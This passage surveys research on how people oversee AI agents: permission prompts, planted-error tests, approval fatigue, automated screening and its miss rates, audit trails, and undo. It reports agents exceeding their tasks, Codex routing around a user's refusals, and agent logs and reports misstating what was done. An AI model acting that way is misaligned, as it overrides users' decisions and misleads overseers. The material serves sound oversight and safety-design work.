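People who use agents every day rely on rougher judgments. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Response | Request or circumstance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
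| More likely to grant | The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Clearly bounded access | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | The request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |

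These answers roughly follow the simplified rule. A request that does not fit the task is more likely to be a mistake, and boundaries and isolation limit the loss. Interviewees also considered whether they could recover from an action. One relied on backups and version control but still preferred to delete files personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo the action and how.

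More than half of the respondents said they would never let an agent into their email, which the bookkeeper's task requires. Programmers can often keep an agent within a folder of code, but the bookkeeper has to expose private correspondence to get the reminders sent. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, who may approve in a hurry what they say they would refuse. A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

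Many respondents (56.1%) wanted finer control over what agents could do or reach. Salerno and colleagues comment that agents currently have to "piggy-back" on the permissions of operating systems, which were not made for control this fine. They did not measure this, but it fits the invoice case. An operating system can let a program use a folder or the network, but it has no setting that lets it send only these 12 reminders to these 12 people.

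One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent stayed within its permissions but went beyond the task. A narrower permission would have prevented this, but the user would have had to foresee the problem and find a setting that matched.

Another interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the earlier refusals. Users often want the agent to find an alternative. If the bookkeeper refuses to let the agent open her password file, she may be happy for it to finish the task without a password. But if she refuses a reminder because a client is in mourning, she does not want the agent to send it through the client's web portal instead. Salerno and colleagues want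 users to be able to indicate whether they are refusing the method or the action itself. A prompt could offer "not this way" and "do not do this at all", and the software would then have to enforce the second answer on every route.

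## Do people catch an agent's mistakes while it works?

Whether a permission prompt is worth showing depends partly on d, the chance that a user catches an error when prompted. Researchers have begun to measure d, mostly with programmers.

### Errors planted on purpose

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test. Anthropic had a stake in the result because it wanted its coding agent, Claude Code, to replace most permission prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which the test compared with people doing the same job. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and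 about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so some may have approved a command they would have refused at home. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the decline. But these errors were blatant, and a wrong surname in an email address is much harder to notice. If the bookkeeper did no better than the testers, she would miss about six in seven misdirected reminders.

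People catch mistakes better when they can examine the agent's work, though not as well as they think. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent writing the programs. Two of the six programs were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent, and they were warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

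Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and their success with silent defects rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. The feedback may have helped, or the improvement may have come from practice. An obvious failure seems to make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

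Knowing the programming language helped. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, but the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### How experienced developers keep watch

Developers who use agents at work don't try to watch everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and identified four kinds of oversight:

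- **Setting limits in advance.** One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Planning with the agent.** Developers agreed on a design with it and divided the job into small parts that they could test separately.
- **Watching it work.** This meant reading the agent's log or its stated reasoning, and stopping it if it went astray.
- **Reviewing the result.** Developers read the changed code, ran tests, or had another model look it over.

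Participants rarely watched the agent work. Most never chose to read its reasoning while it ran, and the others mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the tasks were too small to give them much to watch. Correcting an agent midway also helped little. When one developer gave it new instructions, it did not get back on track, and the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

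Reviewing finished code was hard too, because the developers had not written it and there was so much of it. They assumed the agent had done what its plan described, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed for anything odd. When they knew too little about a subject to judge, they trusted the agent. One developer had reviewed every line of a feature they shipped in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and thought the lines "looked legit".

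That last habit is the most worrying, because users trust the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. The bookkeeper would be in that position if she asked an agent to fill in a tax form for a country she had never dealt with.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. That is fair, but relying on passing tests lets defects through. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the silent defects passed the supplied checks, and participants let 61% of them through. The interviewees were also well-equipped specialists with a professional duty to review their work. A person using an agent at home would probably check less.

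### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users approve them without reading. Security researchers call this approval fatigue when it happens because there are many prompts. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the agent's actions may be correct.

Suppose that a share p of the actions are wrong, that users catch a share d of the wrong ones, and that they never refuse a correct one. The approval rate is then:

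**1 − p × d**

Users would approve 97% of an agent's actions if 3% were wrong and they caught every one, or if 22% were wrong and they caught 13.6% of those. To distinguish attentive users from careless ones, researchers need to know which actions were wrong, for instance by planting errors.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which Anthropic interprets as closer scrutiny. That may be right, but plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands do, because people often discover what they want when they see a plan.

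Better evidence of fatigue comes from what people say and how they change their settings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission prompts altogether or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

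*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 cases, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine even to a careful reader, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

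Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something needs correction. This is plausible, but the increase in interruptions does not show that they watch more closely, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer object at the prompt and must interrupt instead. Salerno and colleagues similarly caution that users may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, not because they trust the agent more.

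Users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A stalled agent is easy to notice, but participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey expected the more serious failures to be harder to spot.

### Checking the plan and the steps

If people do scrutinize plans more closely than single actions, it might be better to have them check the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent, built on the now obsolete model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither.

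Participants also said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a correct plan or execution, or distrusted a faulty one. Random guessing would therefore score 50% on average.

| What participants could do | People | Correct results | Calibrated trust in the plan | Calibrated trust in the execution |
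|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63 | 54% | 51% | 66% |
| Correct the actions | 64 | 53% | 50% | 65% |
| Edit the plan | 61 | 47% | 50% | 64% |
| Both | 60 | 56% | 50% | 65% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant. The last column leaves out cases where a participant's edits made the plan worse. This happened often enough to lower the average quality of the plans.

The averages combine tasks where user involvement helped with tasks where it hurt. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. No one got the right result without plan editing, and 10% to 13% did with it. But when participants could edit a correct plan for setting an alarm, success fell from roughly 92% to 78%. For a trip to Japan, the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary. Correcting individual actions raised success from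 about 5% to 23%, so most people still missed the error or failed to fix it.

Participants were poor at recognizing faulty plans. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. The flawed plans were for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest, so participants had reason to be careful. He et al. suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. Taking part in both stages increased participants' workload.

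Current models would make fewer mistakes on such short tasks, so each check would be less necessary. But one wrong detail in a well-written plan would be no easier to spot. The experiment suggests that the bookkeeper would do better to check the recipients at the moment of sending than to approve a tidy list of steps beforehand.

### The argument that oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with use. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as a machine takes over the routine work, its operator loses practice and stops following the situation closely. The operator still has to handle the rare and difficult cases, and is now least prepared for them.

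An agent's user also has to approve actions that arrive faster than she can follow, so she tires and begins to approve them by habit. According to Mitchell and colleagues, supervising an agent therefore erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use human approval to train and evaluate their models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would then make the next users less careful.

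The evidence for these claims is uneven. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about fatigue within a session. The claim about long-term skill loss relies largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but do not show that it has happened. *Looks Fine to Me* indirectly supports their concern. In that study, programming skill helped people find defects but familiarity with agents did not, so programmers who lost skill because they stopped programming might miss more defects.

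One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. Participants improved after they saw their results, which suggests that people can adapt if they learn what they missed, but in ordinary use nobody tells them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that employers provide that feedback by planting known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who missed several could take a break or get more training. They acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. A self-employed bookkeeper could use the same method privately. Her software would occasionally show her a fake reminder with the wrong address, then tell her whether she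 had caught the error.

### Fewer questions and automatic checks

The best argument against this pessimism is that people might catch more mistakes if agents asked them to check less often, at better moments, and left routine checks to software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend these changes, along with reviewing related actions in batches. But they argue that no interface can fully solve the problem, and that organizations also need to schedule breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI.

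An agent asks for permission less often when it can act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Letting the agent act without asking is safe only if someone has set the sandbox's limits correctly.

Lasting permissions can also be narrower. ConLeash, the program tested in *Options, Not Clicks*, limits what each "Always Allow" covers, so a user who clicks it to dismiss a prompt grants less access. Participants also wrote their own rules, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company.

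A policy that spares the user's attention by asking fewer questions can still leave out an important one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates attacks on an agent whose user becomes more likely to approve with each prompt. When the software asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that the software allowed without asking accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. In another scenario, an attacker who split a payment into small parts always got it through unless the software also limited the total. The rate at which the simulated user tires is an assumption, so the percentages are not predictions.

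Automatic screening has the strongest experimental result. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so in this test a person checking the commands it let through would have added very little.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have given the agent different work in each. A model also graded the harm.

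Screening can also fail. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. A catch rate also doesn't count false alarms, so software that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense as an extra precaution, but it leaves some of the most consequential decisions to reviewers who may be as inattentive as the company's testers.

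### Away from code

The bookkeeper could be better or worse than a programmer at catching errors. She can't test a reminder the way a programmer can test code, but she knows her clients, and "Send to Hartley Ltd" is much easier to understand than a shell command. The 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment is therefore a reason to be wary of prompts in general, but a poor estimate of her own d.

The closest evidence on desktop work comes from Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They gave 12 employees of a large technology company Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a browser, run code and edit files. Participants could change the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. They supervised three tasks at once, which many said they would want to do in practice.

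Participants often accepted a wrong result even though they had every opportunity to intervene. Of the attempts that ran to the end, one in nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. The researchers had not planted these errors, and the figures combine the agent's mistakes with the person's failure to correct them, so they do not give a detection rate.

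In a later study, 12 people checked an agent's finished answers using a new layout that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the old layout but were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed "reasonable".

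Knowledge of the subject can still give a person an advantage. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Other agents often caught errors, so the person did not necessarily overlook the rest. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person could also judge whether a result made physical sense. The bookkeeper could similarly doubt that a client who always pays early owes three months' fees.

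These results don't show how often a blind person would catch an error. A screen reader speaks a prompt in order, so she might hear the wrong name before she reached the "allow" button, or she might skip straight to the button after hearing many prompts. Researchers could find out by repeating the planted-error test with screen reader users.

Automatic screening may also work less well for her emails than for code. Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. All 12 reminders are irreversible and go to outsiders, so these criteria can't separate the one with the wrong address from the 11 with the right one. To stop only the wrong one, the software would have to compare each recipient with the client named on the invoice.

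## How can a user find out afterwards what the agent did, and undo it?

Some mistakes will get past both the bookkeeper and any automatic check. She may learn of one only when a client calls to ask why he got a reminder about someone else's invoice. By then the agent has finished, and she has to work out what happened, whether anything else went wrong, and how much she can undo.

### What people want to know afterwards

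Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38 about OpenClaw and similar agents. The participants ranged from people with little technical knowledge to developers who had deployed such agents. The researchers talked them through two situations, one in which the agent installed a "skill" (an add-on package that gives it new abilities) and one in which it got a programming project running on the user's computer.

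Few participants first weighed the risks. Fourteen described pressure, urgency or influence from others, such as a fear of being left behind at work. Twelve sensed danger but could not explain what a skill could do. Some thought it was a set of reusable instructions, and others suspected that it ran code. Participants could name documents or passwords as things an agent might reach, but they often overlooked browser data, system settings and programs left running in the background. That makes auditing harder, because someone who does not know an agent can create a scheduled task will not look for one.

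Participants were often unsure whether they could tell what an agent had changed. One feared a single obvious disaster less than an agent that "quietly changed several things" and left them unable to explain later why their computer behaved differently. Participants also doubted that uninstalling the agent would remove everything. One asked how they would know whether it had added packages, changed settings or left a file of credentials somewhere. The doubt is reasonable, since removing a program does not reverse what it did, and the bookkeeper's misfiled invoice would stay in the wrong folder if she uninstalled her agent.

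Participants wanted a record afterwards as well as warnings beforehand. They asked what the agent had touched, changed, downloaded and opened, and why. One participant wanted to know what had led to each change, while another mainly wanted a summary of what was still there.

Peng and Li do not report how many people held these views on auditing. They had also shown participants rough mock-ups of such a record, which may have prompted some of the requests. But eight of the Virginia Tech students, who had seen no mock-ups beforehand, were surprised by a file the agent had saved without telling them.

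### A record of one misdirected email

Peng and Li used the interviews to design AgentTrace, a prototype for examining an agent's work after the agent has finished. It divides the action trace into five kinds of entry, which they call entities. The table shows these entities for an invented case in which the agent sends Hartley Ltd's reminder to Hartwell Ltd, another client that owes money.

| Entity | What it records | Entry for the misdirected reminder |
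|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent did, when, and with what result | Sent reminder 7 of 12 at 10:42; the mail server accepted it |
| Resource | The files, accounts, addresses and other objects it touched | Invoice 217, the client list, the bookkeeper's mail account, Hartwell's address |
| Authority | The tool, account and approval under which it acted | The mail program on her computer, signed in as her; no separate approval for this message; no third-party skill |
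| Trigger | What prompted the action | Her request for 12 reminders, then a search of the client list for "Hart", which returned two firms |
| Persistence delta | What remains afterwards | A message outside her control, a copy in her "sent" folder, and the word "reminded" beside Hartley's name in the client list |

The last row shows that the bookkeeper has to apologize to Hartwell, remind Hartley, and correct the client list. Without the record, she could easily forget to correct the list, and then Hartley might never get a reminder.

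AgentTrace presents these entries in five views:

- The task timeline groups small actions into readable steps. The bookkeeper would see "Send reminders" and could expand it to show all 12 messages.
- The resource touch map lists what the agent touched, grouped by type or sensitivity. Here it would show 11 client addresses for 12 reminders, because Hartwell's address was used twice.
- The permission and authority history shows which account and tool the agent used at each step, and whether anyone had approved it.
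- The action provenance inspector links each action to its trigger.
- The persistent change summary lists what outlasts the task, including the 40 moved files and the edited client list.

If a hidden instruction in an invoice had caused the agent to write to Hartwell, the trigger entry should point to that invoice. However, it is easier for software to record what an agent read before it acted than to establish which part led to the action. Peng and Li intend the provenance view to help users understand an action or become suspicious of it, without settling the cause. Whether the bookkeeper can believe the entries is a separate problem.

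### How much the record helped

To test AgentTrace, Peng and Li recruited 12 people with varying technical experience. Each person examined three finished tasks, both in AgentTrace and as a chat-style summary with a simplified text log. In the first task, the agent had set up a programming project and changed system settings along the way. In the second, it had installed a third-party skill to connect to an outside service. In the third, it had successfully automated a job but also opened a network connection point and left something running or scheduled.

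Participants answered factual questions about what the agent had done, picked out risky actions, and described what they would inspect, undo or remove. The researchers scored these recovery plans from 0 to 4.

| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Recovery planning, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
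| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Self-rated control, out of 7 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Self-rated calibration of trust, out of 7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

All seven differences were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.008. With the summary, participants often understood that the task had succeeded but could not tell what else had changed. Their recovery plans were vague, such as "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named particular files, packages and scheduled tasks, but they still missed about a quarter of the risky actions.

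Participants most often praised the timeline, the persistent change summary and the permission history. Some found the provenance inspector harder to understand, especially when they couldn't tell whether an action came from the user's request, a skill's setup instructions or the agent's own planning. The bookkeeper would need the inspector to find out whether her agent had been misled by something in an invoice.

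The gains are large, but their size in everyday use is uncertain. The interface was a mock-up and the researchers had planted the risky actions in the traces, so the experiment didn't test whether software could capture such actions from a working agent. Participants also saw the same scenarios in both conditions. The researchers varied which interface came first, but a person who had already found the background process would know to look for it the second time. AgentTrace may also have helped partly because it contained more information than the simplified log.

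The trust result is the weakest evidence that AgentTrace helped, because participants rated their own judgment and the researchers did not compare their trust with the agent's reliability. In the Magentic-UI study, a better layout made people more confident even when they were wrong. Participants' factual answers and the risky actions they found are stronger evidence.

### Why a complete log is not enough

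A raw log lists everything in the order it happened. For the invoice task, the log could contain 150 actions, each with a screenshot and some text about the agent's reasoning. The entry for the misfiled invoice would look like the entries for the other 39. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said that after missing a point in the trace, "it's hard for me to go back."

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of arranging the same information for people reviewing an agent's work. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two finished research runs, which had taken an agent about 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, reports and other items. They reviewed one run in a chat window with a document viewer, and the other in the Atlas interface, which adds a tree that starts from the user's goal and branches at each decision. The tree also shows options the agent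 rejected or postponed. Participants could step through it one decision at a time and read what the agent had done and why.

The chat transcript also included the rejected options, but participants often failed to find them. For making decisions clear, they gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 and the chat window 3.8. Their median workload rating was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas, down from 12.0 with the chat window. These ratings are opinions, and nobody checked whether participants had understood the runs correctly. Some participants found the two interfaces equally useful for judging whether the findings met their goal.

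Grouping the agent's actions by goal would suit the bookkeeper better than a chronological log because her questions are about clients. Under "Hartley Ltd" she could see the invoice, its folder, the amount owed and the address that received the reminder, so the wrong address would appear next to the client's name. VibeTrace, a tool for coding agents described in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), has a similar structure, which lets users move from a whole request down to single actions.

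Some evidence suggests that a better layout helps people find facts as well as feel better informed. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about finished runs in two interfaces that offered the same kinds of information. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with an existing dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the gap. However, participants knew from the questions what to look for and from the quiz where to look, whereas the bookkeeper would have to notice the wrong address without being asked about it.

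What the layout emphasizes also matters. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that came between the two described earlier, 12 people judged finished answers in three experimental layouts:

| Layout | Wrong answers recognized | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Written answer with links to evidence | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

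Each layout had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. But the flowchart's low score fits people's tendency to accept a wrong answer when the process seems reasonable. A list of assumptions directs attention to the agent's guesses. In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the users in those runs noticed. The estimate would have been harder to miss if a line had read "Assumed the child's price."

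A checklist can also mislead. The researchers filled theirs in by hand from the agent's own account, and deliberately ticked any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to meet. An automatic checklist that relied on the agent's account would also show those requirements as met.

### Comparing before and after

The bookkeeper may not need to read the agent's steps if she can compare her folders before and after the task. A list of 40 files with their old and new locations would be much shorter than the log, and she would easily notice any extra change.

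Programmers already review changes this way, and *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the structure of a whole program. The tool maps the program's parts and marks what an agent has added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used it for a week on their own projects. It helped them see whether the agent had stayed within the scope of the request and notice unexpected side effects. Because the projects had no known set of errors, the trial could not measure how many unwanted changes the developers missed.

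A before-and-after comparison misses actions that change nothing on the computer. If the agent opened the payroll folder and read it, the two versions would be identical, and the bookkeeper would need AgentTrace's list of touched resources to find out that the agent had been in the folder.

Comparing the visible results is also a poor way to check a spreadsheet, because a wrong formula can produce a believable number. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that users should take part in the work as it happens rather than only review it afterwards. Their Excel agent, PISTA, stops whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains the step and shows the formula and the cells involved. If the user corrects the step, PISTA redoes the later ones in a new version and keeps the old version for comparison.

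In a study comparing PISTA with an ordinary agent, 16 people caught errors that the researchers say a review at the end would not have revealed. This is plausible for formulas, which are easier to check one at a time. But the user has to be present whenever PISTA stops, which removes much of the benefit of delegating. PISTA's explanations and saved versions would also be useful to someone who read them later.

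Short replays could help when a written description and the screen disagree, as with the miscounted shopping cart in the Magentic-UI study. There is less evidence for replays than for the other methods. A blind user would also need the same moments described in text.

A replay for the bookkeeper should also show what the agent did without doing it again. *ARE* (2025), a simulated environment for testing agents, lets developers return to an earlier moment, edit the agent's action and run the task again from there. That is safe with a simulated inbox, but rerunning the task in the bookkeeper's real inbox could send the reminders twice.

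### What undo can restore

Once the bookkeeper has found a mistake, she can reverse it only if the necessary information still exists. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a deleted database, whose contents nobody can reconstruct from the command that deleted it. Every tool in that system has one part that saves whatever a reversal will need, one that performs the action, and one that can restore the earlier state.

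For files, the simplest method is a log of changes with saved copies. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes this method in OpenDev, a coding agent. When the user asks for an undo, OpenDev reverses the most recent file operation by deleting a file it created, restoring the old contents of one it modified, or bringing back one it deleted.

This log covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools. If the agent runs a script that rewrites 20 files, the log may contain none of those changes. OpenDev therefore also takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files. It stores the snapshots in a hidden repository managed by Git, a version-control program, and keeps them separate from the user's own Git history. To undo a step, OpenDev compares the current files with the snapshot and restores those that differ. But restoring files does not stop a background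 process or uninstall a program, so a user worried about what an agent has left behind also needs the list of persistent changes.

Another method is to stage changes, which means preparing them without putting them into effect, as with a draft email. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), the software holds reversible changes in a temporary buffer, then either commits or discards them. The bookkeeper could review the proposed filing of all 40 invoices before any file moved.

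When the earlier state cannot be restored, the agent or the user may be able to take a compensating action, which makes up for an effect without erasing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. Its system, TaskVM, derives the compensating steps from its record of completed actions, so an incomplete record would make the recovery incomplete.

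### Testing whether undo works

Undoing an agent's change can itself cause damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compares three ways to reverse an agent's edit to a text file that someone else may have edited since, testing each on four versions of the file. The first restores the saved copy. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

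| Change after the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file for a person to resolve | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| The same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file for a person to resolve | Leaves the file for a person to resolve |

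The results were the same for all four versions, and they matter to anyone who finds a mistake late. If the agent wrongly marked Hartley as reminded in the morning and the bookkeeper recorded a payment in the same list that afternoon, restoring the morning's copy would erase the payment. An undo button should therefore remove only the agent's change, or show her the conflict if it can't.

Whether an action can be undone may also depend on details the user never sees. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. In another test, a documented way of undoing a Git commit restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

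These tests used small artificial files and databases, and the researchers chose cases likely to expose problems. None of the tests had two people editing a file at the same moment. The results show ways undo can fail, but not how often it fails on people's computers.

Even specialists find it hard to say in advance what can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible effects, and put 115 in the last class. When Sufi reviewed a selection with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original class and 67 were closer to the irreversible end. AI had also helped draft the original classes, so neither set of ratings can be assumed correct. This disagreement is a reason for caution about Salerno and colleagues' advice that permission prompts should tell users whether they can undo an action. Users could become less careful if a prompt wrongly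 labelled an action as reversible.

The user may also need to correct the agent's memory. If it has stored Hartwell's address under Hartley's name, it will repeat the mistake next month even after the bookkeeper has corrected everything else. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a version of an agent's entire long-term memory after each change, so a user can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier one. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context together with the files and other parts of its environment, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt for the agent to use when it tries again.

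Such systems are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, concludes that rollback is the function researchers have built least. It also notes that the benchmarks where rollback is most needed check whether an action was right, but not whether the agent can trace and undo a wrong one.

### Messages and payments

None of these methods can retrieve the reminder from Hartwell. If the bookkeeper restored her mail program to its state that morning, the copy in her "sent" folder would disappear, but Hartwell would still have the message.

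Restoring the agent could make things worse. If it goes back to a point before it sent the reminders, it may send them all again, including the 11 that were right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar danger when an agent acts but never receives confirmation. If the agent tries again, it may duplicate the action. After a restore, it may also word the request slightly differently, so that the receiving service treats it as new. If the request was a payment, the user could pay twice. It is safer for the agent to check what the service has already done before trying again. According to the paper, none of the recovery systems it compares removes the need for this check.

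Researchers disagree about how to classify a mistaken message. *Task-State Governance* holds that a second message can make up for a wrong notification. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* counts every sent email as irreversible, because the software cannot restore the earlier state by itself. Waghmare and Sufi also count a message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

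Which view fits better depends on the content of the message. If the agent reminds a client who has already paid, an apology repairs most of the harm. If the agent tells Hartwell what Hartley owes, Hartwell will still know the amount after an apology. Payments also vary in how fully they can be undone. A refund may restore the balance, but it can depend on the recipient's cooperation, take days and fail to cover the cost of being short of money in the meantime.

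For these actions, the user has to check them before they take effect outside the computer. Some mail programs already hold each message for a few seconds so that the user can click "undo send". A few seconds would not be enough for 12 reminders sent while the bookkeeper was at lunch, but the agent could leave them in an outbox until she returned.

Leaving irreversible actions until last can also give the user time to catch mistakes. *CoAgent*, which coordinates several agents working at once, labels external emails and payments as unrecoverable and holds them back until the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work. A single agent could likewise file all 40 invoices before sending any reminders. If the bookkeeper then found one of Hartley's invoices in Hartwell's folder, she would know to check both addresses before the reminders went out.

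## What makes the record reliable, and what does it expose?

A well-designed record can lead the bookkeeper to the reminder that went to Hartwell Ltd instead of Hartley Ltd, but only if its entries are true. Those entries can come from the agent's own report, from the reasoning its model writes out while choosing actions, or from events that the operating system or an application records. Each can mislead her in a different way:

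| Source | Possible entry for the misdirected reminder | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | "All 12 clients reminded" | It may claim work the agent did not do, or leave out a problem |
| Stated reasoning | "Found Hartley's address in the client list" | It may repeat the agent's mistake or omit what led to the action |
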